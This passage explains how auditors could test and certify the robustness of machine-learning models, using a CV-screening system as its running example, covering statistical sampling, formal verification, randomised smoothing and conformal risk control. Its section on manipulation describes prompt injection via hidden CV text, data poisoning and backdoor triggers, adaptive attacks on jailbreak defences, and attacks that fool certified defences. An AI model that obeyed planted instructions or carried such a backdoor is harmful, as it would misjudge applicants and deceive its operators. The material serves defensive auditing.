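3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a formula called the Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and check again. If that fails too, report no result.
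4. Use the bell curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's confidence would exceed a set threshold.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 variants of an image. The wrong-answer scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, so a threshold of 0.6 lay about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About 96 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point, and this is the robustness score. Counting the failures would also have worked here, because about 4 per cent of the variants should cross the threshold. The bell curve is useful when failures are too rare to show up in the sample.

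gRoMA extends the method from single inputs to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, drew 100 images from each of ten categories, such as airplanes and cats, ran RoMA on those that the model classified correctly, and averaged the results. The categories scored between 99.52 and 99.91 per cent.

The symbol δ means the acceptable failure probability in the first stage of the scheme, but in RoMA it is the confidence threshold, and in gRoMA it is the largest acceptable change in a confidence score. An authority that set δ without saying which of these it meant would leave the certificate open to dispute.

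More seriously, both methods, like other measures of robustness, leave out the model's ordinary errors. gRoMA skips the images that the model misclassifies to begin with, which were more than 6% of those in the experiment. Levy and Perl nevertheless describe the result as an upper bound on the system's "true failure rate".

### How accurate the estimates are

The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison with exact calculation. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) used an algorithm that divides the whole range of possible inputs and computes exactly what share of them cause a violation. On the six small networks where the algorithm finished within 24 hours, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percentage point of the exact figure. RoMA took about eight minutes per network.

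This is a good result for common failures, but the six networks had violation rates between 10.6 and 95.35 per cent. An error of 1 percentage point matters little at those rates but would be ten times a limit of 0.1 per cent. The two largest errors both made the network look more robust than it was. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA gave scores of 97 to 99 per cent, but the exact algorithm ran out of time, so nobody knows how accurate those scores are. Natan Levy co-wrote all these papers, so independent confirmation would strengthen the case.

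The method also requires normally distributed scores. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13 per cent of images produced them before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. An average over these cases leaves out the inputs on which the method failed, and those inputs may not be typical.

Normality is a particular problem for text. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz introduced typing errors into film reviews, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimates for two versions of a model were still close, at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent against exact values of 94.61 and 93.84. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee is lost in such cases. They suggest either counting every possible change, which is rarely practical, or redefining ε so that the scores become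 normal, for instance by testing synonyms instead of typing errors. The second option would make the certificate less useful to the recruitment company, because its applicants will still make typing errors.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure

For the braking system, Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, or one failure in a billion hours, a figure from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains its origin. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures of this severity combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among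 them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

The figure is therefore a share of a rough estimate, and aviation regulators don't rely on it alone. The FAA says that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. The figure also doesn't apply to single failures, which must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely they are. If a car relied on one vision model to see pedestrians, that model's failure would be a single failure of this kind. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means strict control of how engineers specify, build and check the system.

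Testing alone could hardly demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per case. By the formula for failure-free tests, 99 per cent confidence would require about 4.6 billion cases without a failure. At 10,000 applications a day, the recruitment company would need about 1,260 years to receive that many.

Levy and Perl propose calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires far more cases. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls below the true mean by more than a margin t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to α gives n = ln(1/α) / (2t²). Because the margin is squared, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence (α = 0.01) requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases.

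| Acceptable failure rate | Confidence | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed for a Hoeffding margin of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | About 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The gRoMA experiment used a margin of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times wider than 10⁻⁹. Even that margin depended on the bell curve, because the inequality requires a range that contains all the values, and the researchers used five standard deviations on either side of the average. With the full range from 0 to 1 and 100 images, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding the margin would be about 61 per cent, which is too high to certify anything.

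RoMA's shortcut doesn't solve the problem either. On a bell curve, a value with a 10⁻⁹ probability of being exceeded lies six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 samples usually lies little more than three above it. The estimate would depend entirely on assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data.

There is also a mismatch of units. The braking scenario sets a limit per hour and then compares it with the probability that a change to an image causes an error, which is a rate per input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how to convert one into the other. If a system handles K inputs per hour for t hours and may fail with probability P over that time, the acceptable failure rate per input is:

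p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt)

With P = 10⁻⁹, ten hours of operation and ten inputs a second, p is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, far below the original figure. The conversion assumes that failures on different inputs are independent, which is doubtful for successive camera images. A car may also miss a pedestrian in one image but brake safely after the next, so the authority would have to define what counts as a failure of the whole system.

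For the screening system, a limit set per hour is more than 400 times stricter than the same limit set per application. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per application would allow one error in about 274 years, and 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow one in about 114,000 years. Neither is a sensible target for recruitment. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes a similar choice of unit in nuclear engineering. The protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England acts only when something goes wrong, so it was required to have a failure probability of 10⁻³ each time it is needed. A limit per decision suits the screening system for the same reason, and a test can verify a limit of that size.

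### Testing for wrongful rejections

Suppose the company's risk analysis limits wrongful rejections to 1 per cent of all rejections. The auditors draw 299 rejected applications at random, and the recruiters find that every rejection was justified, so the model passes. But if 5 per cent of rejected applicants have taken several years out to care for a relative, the sample contains only about 15 of them. Even if all 15 rejections were justified, the wrongful rejection rate in that group could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

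The company should therefore set a separate requirement for career breaks, and the auditors should draw a separate sample for it. If the certificate reports the two results as separate claims, the Bonferroni correction lowers α to 0.025 for each and raises each sample to 368. If two recruiters each spend five minutes on every application, reviewing all 736 would take about 120 hours in total. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the review would take about 1,230 hours, which is expensive but possible for a company that makes nearly three million rejections a year.

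The model as described would almost certainly fail the test. Because 1.25 per cent of its rejections are wrongful, it has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through the general sample of 368 without an error. The company would have to improve the model or send more doubtful cases to recruiters before paying for the test.

RoMA estimates how often a random typing error would turn a pass into a rejection, which also matters to applicants. If the limit is 0.1 per cent, the auditors can test it without the bell curve. They take 2,995 applications that the model passed, put one random typing error into each, and run the model again. If none becomes a rejection, the rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. No recruiter has to read anything, because the auditors only check whether the model's answer changed. The result covers accidental errors only, not deliberate manipulation.

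## Testing resistance to manipulation

To test the model against applicants who set out to beat it, the auditors first need a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The certificate will hold only for the attackers in that statement. The screening system has at least four:

| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant | To reach a recruiter | The job advertisement and the results of their own applications | Their own CV and form |
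| A paid CV service | To get many clients through | The results of thousands of applications | Its clients' CVs |
| A supplier of training data | To favour graduates of one school | What kind of data the company buys | Training examples and their labels |
| Someone with a stolen copy of the model | To sell a reliable way through | The model's weights | CVs, after unlimited private trials |

The applicant and the CV service are black-box attackers, who see only the system's answers. The thief is a white-box attacker, who can inspect the weights and calculate which changes would move the score most. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that white-box attacks did more damage in tests on image models, even with smaller changes. Auditors who give their testers the weights therefore get a more cautious result, which stays useful if the model leaks.

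### The main kinds of attack

Hidden text in a CV can work as an ordinary evasion attack, by repeating words that raise the CV's score, or as a prompt injection, by giving a language model instructions. These attacks need separate tests, because a model unaffected by repeated keywords may still follow an instruction.

Poisoning alters the training data, so if an attacker uses it to make a model favour one school, that school's graduates don't have to alter their CVs. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker usually plants by poisoning. The model behaves normally until an application contains the trigger, perhaps an odd phrase, and then gives a high score. Ordinary test applications don't contain the phrase, so the model passes the test.

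Attack tests, proofs and statistical guarantees mostly deal with altered inputs. To look for poisoning, auditors can change only the school's name in a sample of applications and see whether the scores move, but this works only for schools they think of checking. When they don't know the trigger, they have to rely more on records of where the training data came from and on searches for planted examples, like the one in Anisetti and colleagues' malware detector.

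### Why random tests cannot replace a search

Suppose 1 in 1,000 rewordings of a rejected CV would turn the rejection into a pass. A test that averages over random rewordings would give a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent, but an applicant who tries 1,000 rewordings has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, rising to 95 per cent with 3,000. An applicant who learns from each result will need fewer attempts.

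The gap is even wider when an attacker can make many small changes at once. If a model adds up 10,000 input values and each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 1. If an attacker instead moves every value in the same direction, the total moves by 100. RoMA averages over random changes to an input, so it can't put an upper limit on the effect of changes found by a deliberate search.

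### Attack testing

The most direct evidence of a model's resistance to manipulation comes from having people or programs attack it. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but if every attack fails, there may still be weaknesses that these testers couldn't find with their methods in the time they had. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) warns that models that look robust under current tests may remain open to more sophisticated attacks later.

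The results of a manipulation test depend heavily on whether the testers adapt to the defence. Suppose the company deletes white text before the model reads a CV. If a fixed test only inserts white text, every attack will fail and the company can report a perfect score. A tester who knows about the filter would look for text that the filter keeps but a recruiter overlooks.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that stronger or adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that were supported only by experiments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also got past language models' defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules).

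Adaptive testing takes skilled people, and its price depends mainly on how long they work. The certificate should therefore state the testers' level of access, the time and number of attempts they had, and what counted as a success. Twenty failed attempts by someone who didn't know about the filter are much weaker evidence of robustness than two weeks of failed attempts by a team with access to the weights.

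### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. A program called a verifier takes a range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most 2/255 in each colour value, and calculates limits on what each layer of the network can output. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the network gives that label to every input in the range.

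These limits are often too wide at first. Take a toy model that calculates 2a − a, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the pass mark is 0.75. A verifier that treats the two terms separately gets a lowest score of 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, so it can't prove that every input passes. If it splits the range at 1.0, the lowest score is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 in the lower half and 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9 in the upper half, which completes the proof. Leading verifiers use this method, called branch and bound, on a large scale. Repeated splitting can greatly increase the work, so some proofs don't finish in the time allowed.

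An annual competition shows what verifiers can currently do. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that the required property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

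The winner's 94 per cent doesn't show what share of real models verifiers can handle, because the entrants vote on which problems go into the main track and some designers simplified their networks to make verification feasible. The networks in the text benchmark have about 4,000 parameters, and the two vision transformers, small versions of a design that large image models use, have 68,000 to 76,000. One image classifier has 138 million, but it accounts for only 18 problems.

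Verification can take too long even for small networks. In a separate test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six image networks, and it ran out of time on 2,994. A timeout leaves the answer unknown, so the auditors can't count that input as certified. Widening one network slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images, but timeouts more than doubled, from 658 to 1,433 in 10,000, and certified accuracy fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent.

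Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed model rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for that model. Auditors should run two independent verifiers and check every counterexample on the deployed model.

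Engineers can also make robustness easier to prove by limiting a network's sensitivity when they build it. Suppose the score can't change by more than K for each unit of change in the input. If an input scores m above the cut-off, no change smaller than m/K can alter the decision. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a K that holds for the whole network. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a K of 1,024, which is too loose to be useful.

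Hu and colleagues therefore design their layers to keep the value at 1, and they have scaled the approach to models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Certifying an input then takes a single run of the model. But the company can't add this property to its existing model and would have to design and train a new one.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, because it needs only the model's answers. It produces a statistical guarantee in four steps:

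1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate p, a cautious lower limit on how often the model gives that label to noisy copies.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer within the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values.

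The formula works because the noise around two nearby inputs overlaps. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the label's share can fall from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the share is still at least 91 per cent after a move of 0.5 and at least 63 per cent after a move of 1. After a move of 1.16 it may be down to 50 per cent, and beyond that another label could win. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to a single run of the original model, so the company would have to use that vote for its real decisions.

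The number of copies caps the radius. Even if all N copies get the same label, the auditors can't conclude that every possible copy would. If they accept a probability α of overestimating the label's share, the best lower limit they can claim is p = α^(1/N). With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the caps are:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
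| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A radius of 3 would take about 7 billion copies. More noise also raises the cap, since R is proportional to σ, but it makes the input harder to classify.

The main obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required. Zargarbashi and colleagues run the model 2,000 times per image in their standard set-up. At 10,000 applications a day, the recruitment company would need 20 million runs a day. They propose a substitute that approves or rejects each input based on one noisy copy, after tuning its threshold on a few hundred inputs from normal use. This reduces the number of runs per input from 2,000 to 51, including those needed to choose the label.

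The substitute gives a weaker guarantee than full smoothing. It allows approval of some inputs whose answer an attacker has flipped, as long as they make up no more than 5 per cent of all inputs on average. If every applicant attacked the screening system, that would allow up to 500 wrong approvals a day. The substitute's certified accuracy was also lower on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At a radius of 0.5 with a standard image model, it was 28.0 per cent, against 47.6 per cent for full smoothing.

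### PROSAC's test

Smoothing gives a guarantee for one input at a time. To judge a whole model against a particular attack, an auditor can use PROSAC, Feng and colleagues' test. It certifies a model as (α, ζ)-safe, where α is the highest acceptable share of inputs on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, and ζ is the highest acceptable chance that an unsafe model will pass.

The auditors start by assuming that the attack succeeds on more than a share α of inputs. They run it on a random sample under different settings, such as the number of steps it takes, and calculate a p-value for each combination of settings. The model passes only if the highest p-value is no greater than ζ, so the result holds whichever of these settings an attacker chooses. Trying every combination would take too long, so a search algorithm looks for the most dangerous ones, and the auditors use a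 slightly stricter limit than ζ to allow for its errors.

Feng and colleagues set α at 0.10 and ζ at 0.05 and used 1,000 ImageNet images. By their formula, before any allowance for the search, a model passes if no more than 80 attacks succeed. They tested nine models against four attack algorithms. Larger models generally resisted better than smaller ones, and vision transformers did better than ResNets, an older design. Adversarial training also helped, but it noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

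A PROSAC pass applies to one named attack and one maximum size of change to the input, so a new attack requires a new test. Like any significance level, ζ limits the chance of a false pass but not of a false failure. This is the right priority for a certificate, though a false failure can be expensive for the company.

### Current certified accuracy

These certified accuracy figures, which count only answers that are both right and provably stable, are from 2026:

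| Method | Test data | Change covered | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification, small network | CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | Each colour value by up to 2/255 | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Formal verification, small network | CIFAR-10 | Each colour value by up to 8/255 | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Limited sensitivity (LipNeXt) | ImageNet | Distance of 0.14 | 41.2% | Zargarbashi and colleagues |
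| Smoothing, ResNet | ImageNet | Distance of 0.14 | 56.1% | Zargarbashi and colleagues |
| Smoothing, vision transformer | ImageNet | Distance of 0.5 | 51.6% | Zargarbashi and colleagues |
| Smoothing, language model | News articles, four topics | Three edited tokens | 60.3% | Zargarbashi and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and limits differ and smoothing, unlike a proof, has a small chance of error. But even the best methods leave a third or more of the inputs without a certified right answer. Making a network robust can also greatly reduce its ordinary accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network built for changes of 8/255 gets only 57.2 per cent of unaltered images right.

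The limits are also very small. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spread a distance of 0.5 evenly across them, each would change by about a third of a step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

### Whether certified robustness means security

A certificate for a single input doesn't show whether someone has already altered that input, because clean and manipulated inputs can both receive certificates. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) raised this problem, and *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes it central to its argument. A certificate can even help an attacker. A radius of 0.5 means that no smaller change will work, so the attacker can try only larger ones.

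Researchers have turned this weakness into an attack. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that a certified model gave them a wrong label together with a large radius. The changes were visually subtle but large in distance. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, achieved the same with much smaller changes by concentrating them in the parts of the image that most affect the model's output.

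In one example from Vo and colleagues, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. Changing the image by a distance of 4 gave it a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.23. The 2020 method needed a distance of 13.28 and reached a radius of 1.14. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, and 1.23 is the largest radius that can be certified with those settings. This suggests that every noisy copy of the altered image got the same wrong label.

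The researchers tested 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each model and noise level. Against a group of three models with σ = 0.25, nearly all attacks succeeded when any wrong label counted, and over 80 per cent succeeded when the attacker had to produce a particular label. The first figure may be somewhat high because, according to the paper's appendix, any image not certified with its original label counts as a success, which would include abstentions. Some attacks that failed to produce the chosen label still made the defence abstain, which matters for the fallback. The strongest defence, which uses a second model to remove noise before classification, resisted small changes better.

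Vo and colleagues also describe their changes as imperceptible, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their survey, between 58 and 74 per cent of participants found the new images more natural than those from the 2020 method. The survey compared two attacks and doesn't show that people would fail to notice the changes made by either.

Defenders of certified methods can reply that the certificates are still mathematically valid, which Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both accept. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, the operator should decide on the largest change r that an attacker can make, and accept an answer only if the input that arrives has a certified radius of at least r. The unaltered original must then lie within the certified region, so it has the same label and the attack hasn't changed the answer. In the example from Vo and colleagues, the original was at a distance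 of 4 from the altered image, outside the certified radius of 1.23, so the certificate didn't cover it.

This reply is correct, but it moves the problem to the choice of r. A real attacker need not stay within 1.23. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, a change of 4 would move each colour value by less than three brightness steps. The critics are therefore right that a large radius is no evidence that a label is correct, although it does rule out a precisely defined set of attacks, as the defenders say. A certificate is most useful in applications where something outside the model, such as the physics of a sensor, limits what an attacker can change.

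Some researchers are trying to make the set of changes more realistic. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) replaces the fixed distance with a region stretched along the directions in which similar data vary. This could cover larger naturally occurring changes, but the operator still has to decide whether an attacker would keep to them.

### What works for job applications

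It is hard to find a useful measure of a small change to a CV. Counting edited tokens, which are words or parts of words, works poorly because a single edit can change an important fact, while rewording a whole CV takes hundreds of edits even if no fact changes. For example, "driving licence" and "no driving licence" differ by one token, but for a delivery job they should lead to different decisions. If a certificate covered every one-token edit to such a CV, the model would have to treat both versions alike and get one of them wrong.

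Existing smoothing methods for text certify robustness to too few edits to cover a hidden job advertisement, which contains hundreds of tokens. On the news articles, certified accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent with no edits to 60.3 per cent with three and 14.5 per cent with five. A certificate for three edits might still help against a backdoor, because it would rule out any trigger that an attacker could add in that many edits, even one that the auditors had never thought of.

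Formal verification handles text indirectly. The text benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Its designers rephrased sentences without changing their meaning, converted all the versions and defined a box containing the results. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new rephrasing might fall outside the box.

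The recruitment company could use verification for a narrower purpose. If a small separate network scored the numerical fields in the application form, such as years of experience, a verifier might prove that more experience never lowers the score, since the competition already includes properties of this type. The part of the model that reads CVs would remain unverified.

PROSAC's approach suits the CVs better because it can work with a described attack instead of a distance. The auditors could write a procedure for inserting hidden text and prepare 50 variants with different lengths, positions and wording. They would apply each variant to a random sample of rejected applications and run the altered applications through the whole system, including the software that removes invisible text.

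If no attack succeeds, PROSAC's formula gives the same result as the failure-free test for wrongful rejections, so 299 applications are enough for a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Testing 50 variants of each takes 14,950 runs of the system. If no run turns a rejection into a pass, the auditors can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of rejected applications would pass in any of the 50 variants.

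The limit would apply only to attacks that follow the recipe, so the company also needs adaptive testers. They should have the weights and a description of the filter, and try both keyword stuffing and planted instructions. When an attack works, the company repairs the system and the auditors turn the attack into a new recipe. The auditors then use that recipe to test the repaired system on 299 new applications, because the developers may have used the old ones for the repair. The certificate can include a failure rate for each recipe, but only a description of the effort and findings for the adaptive testing.

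Finally, the company can restrict what real attackers can do so that it matches the threat model more closely. If the system accepts only a few applications per person each month, an applicant can't try 1,000 rewordings, but a CV service with thousands of clients still can. The company would therefore also have to watch for groups of applications with the same unusual wording. If the auditors rely on either measure, the certificate should list it as a condition.

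## Testing what happens when the model is wrong

A model that withstands every attack will still misjudge some honest applicants. The auditors list the ways the system can fail and rank them by harm. For each failure, they then test whether the system detects it, how it responds and whether it recovers.

Engineers usually rank failures by how much harm each one does, how often it happens and how likely it is to go unnoticed. For the screening system, the likelihood of going unnoticed matters most, because nobody reads the rejected applications.

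| Failure | Result | Who would notice | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident rejection of a suitable applicant with an ordinary CV | A lost chance at a job | Nobody | Recruiters read a random sample of rejections |
| Rejection of a suitable applicant with a borderline score | The same | Nobody, unless the system holds the file back | Uncertainty score |
| A scan or a CV in another language | The model scores text it can't use | Perhaps the applicant | Input filter |
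| New job titles or a change in what employers want | More errors of every kind | Recruiters, after weeks | Monitoring and fresh labels |
| Text extraction returns blank pages | The model rejects everyone | Staff, within hours | Alarm on the number of rejections |
| An unsuitable applicant passes | A few wasted minutes | The recruiter | No extra check needed |

The errors in the first two rows do the same harm to each applicant, but they need different tests. An uncertainty score can catch the borderline error but will miss the confident one.

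### Uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score estimates how likely the model is to be wrong about a given input. The simplest score is the model's own confidence, which helps only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right.

A more informative score separates two sources of doubt. Suppose the company trains ten versions of its model and all ten give an applicant a 50 per cent chance of being suitable. The CV itself may be ambiguous, and more training data of the same kind won't help. If five versions say 0 per cent and five say 100, the average is again 50, but now the versions disagree because the training data contained too few similar CVs. Schweighofer and colleagues give the usual formula:

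total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual versions + disagreement between them

The total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit in both cases. It comes entirely from the individual versions' own uncertainty in the first case and from their disagreement in the second. A recruiter can decide either file, but the company can use only the second to work out which training examples to collect.

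Uncertainty scores come with no guarantee and cannot be checked against a true uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore test whether a score is useful. They check whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, whether it is higher for inputs from outside the domain, and whether errors fall when the model answers only the cases with low scores.

### Inputs unlike the training data

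An out-of-domain detector flags inputs that would be very rare in the application domain, meaning any input x whose probability density p(x) is no greater than a small limit ε. Nobody knows p(x) for CVs, so detectors use substitutes. Some measure the distance from x to the training examples. Others compress the input and try to rebuild it, on the theory that a network trained on ordinary CVs will rebuild a strange one badly.

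TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors require the company to define the unusual cases in advance, just as it defines the domain. The company then collects test data for each case, sets the detector's threshold on one part of the data and measures detection on another. The recruitment company might name scans, CVs in other languages and files that aren't CVs. The measured detection rate applies only to those three cases, and the detector may miss other kinds of unusual files.

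Tests should also measure false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 daily applications are outside the domain, and the detector flags 95 of them along with 2 per cent of the rest. Recruiters would receive 293 flagged applications a day, about two thirds of them false alarms.

### Deferring the least certain cases

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty score is low enough and otherwise abstains. Suppose a new version of the screening model makes 500 errors in a day's 10,000 applications, and the company sends recruiters the 1,000 applications the model is least certain about. If those include 300 of the errors, deferral catches 60 per cent of them. The other 200 are among the remaining 9,000 applications, so the error rate there is 2.2 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Deferring 1,000 applications at random would catch only about 50 errors.

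To verify the 60 per cent figure, the auditors have to count errors in both the deferred files and the files the model was sure about. Recruiters will read the 1,000 deferred files anyway, but the remaining 200 errors are among the other 9,000. The auditors therefore need recruiters who can't see the scores to judge a random sample of those 9,000. If a sample of 1,000 contains 22 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total among the 9,000 is about 125 to 300, and the share of errors caught would be between 50 and 71 per cent.

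The auditors also have to separate the kinds of error. Of the 500, suppose 100 are wrongful rejections and 400 are unsuitable applicants whom the model passes. Two versions of the model could both catch 60 per cent:

| Error | Per day | Deferred by version A | Deferred by version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicant rejected | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Unsuitable applicant passed | 400 | 240 | 290 |
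| All errors | 500 | 300 | 300 |

Version B is nearly useless, because a recruiter reads every application that passes, deferred or not. Deferral can help only the people in the first row. Even version A falls well short of the illustrative requirement that the system defer at least 90 in 100 wrongful rejections. The company would do better to stop deferring passes and use all 1,000 places in the queue for doubtful rejections.

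Wrongful rejections are also harder to count. If version A leaves 40 wrongful rejections among 8,200 automatic ones, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five. With so few, the share caught could be anything from 39 to 82 per cent, so the auditors would have to sample over several weeks.

Finally, the company must fix the uncertainty threshold before the test and keep using it afterwards. A threshold that defers the least certain 10 per cent of one day's batch will defer more than 1,000 CVs on a day with many unusual ones.

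### Guarantees for the cases the model answers

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, show how to certify a selective predictor. Let s(x) be the model's reliability score and t the threshold. The quantity to limit is the error rate among answered cases:

R(t) = P(wrong | s(x) ≥ t)

The auditors label a fresh random sample of answered cases and apply the same kind of binomial test as they would for any other error rate. They must settle the score, the groups, the order in which they try thresholds and the distribution of cases before they draw the sample.

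Priye and colleagues are mainly interested in how often a good model gets no certificate because there are too few labels. With an error limit of 10 per cent and a true error rate of 5 per cent, one group needs 179 labelled cases for an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the auditors certify fifty groups at once, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9 per cent, close to the limit, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

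Priye and colleagues warn against merging groups that the law or fairness requires to stay separate, which a company short of labels may be tempted to do when groups are small. If the recruitment company merged applicants with career breaks into a larger group, it might obtain a certificate while hiding the failure that the auditors were looking for.

Conformal risk control takes a different route. The company chooses a loss, such as 1 when the system automatically rejects a suitable applicant and 0 otherwise, and a setting λ that controls how many doubtful rejections go to recruiters. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next case stays at or below a limit α if the company picks the smallest λ for which

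n/(n + 1) × average loss on n labelled cases + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 in this example. With 4,999 labelled applications and α = 0.2 per cent, the company widens the band of deferred rejections until no more than nine of the 4,999 are wrongful automatic rejections, since (9 + 1)/5,000 = 0.2 per cent. This would limit wrongful automatic rejections to an average of at most 20 a day.

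The theorem has two main conditions. The loss must never rise as λ increases, which holds here because sending more files to recruiters can only remove automatic rejections. The data must also be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the labelled applications and the new one is equally likely.

The error rate among answered cases can break the first condition, because deferring more files reduces the number of answered cases as well as the number of errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such losses and applies it to selective image classification. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that "expected" means an average over both the labelled data and the new case. A company with an unlucky set of labels may therefore exceed its limit all year. Priye and colleagues' certificate bounds the chance of this.

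Conformal prediction, the older method from which risk control developed, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. This does not limit the error rate among the cases a system answers. In tests with changing data, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that conformal sets exceeded a 10 per cent limit on such errors in a third to a half of cases. The paper also recommends reporting how many cases a system answers, since a system that always abstains never exceeds a limit.

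### When the data change

Both kinds of guarantee depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Priye and colleagues tested a model that sorts customer requests, aiming for 90 per cent of its answers to be correct. When 30 per cent of requests fell outside the supported topics, only 75.3 per cent of its answers were correct. Reweighting the labelled cases to match the new mix raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the model then answered fewer than half the requests.

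A change in the right answers is harder to correct for, for example when employers start asking for a skill they used to ignore. The CVs look the same, so reweighting the inputs cannot help, and the company needs new labels. In Priye and colleagues' simulation, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected a small change of this kind only 11.3 per cent of the time.

If the share of suitable applicants rises but suitable and unsuitable CVs each look the same as before, detectors based on confidence or on the inputs will miss the change. *SHIFT-JEV* found that a simple statistical test on the model's decisions caught 95 to 99 per cent of such changes. The recruitment company could run such a test every day on the numbers of passes and rejections.

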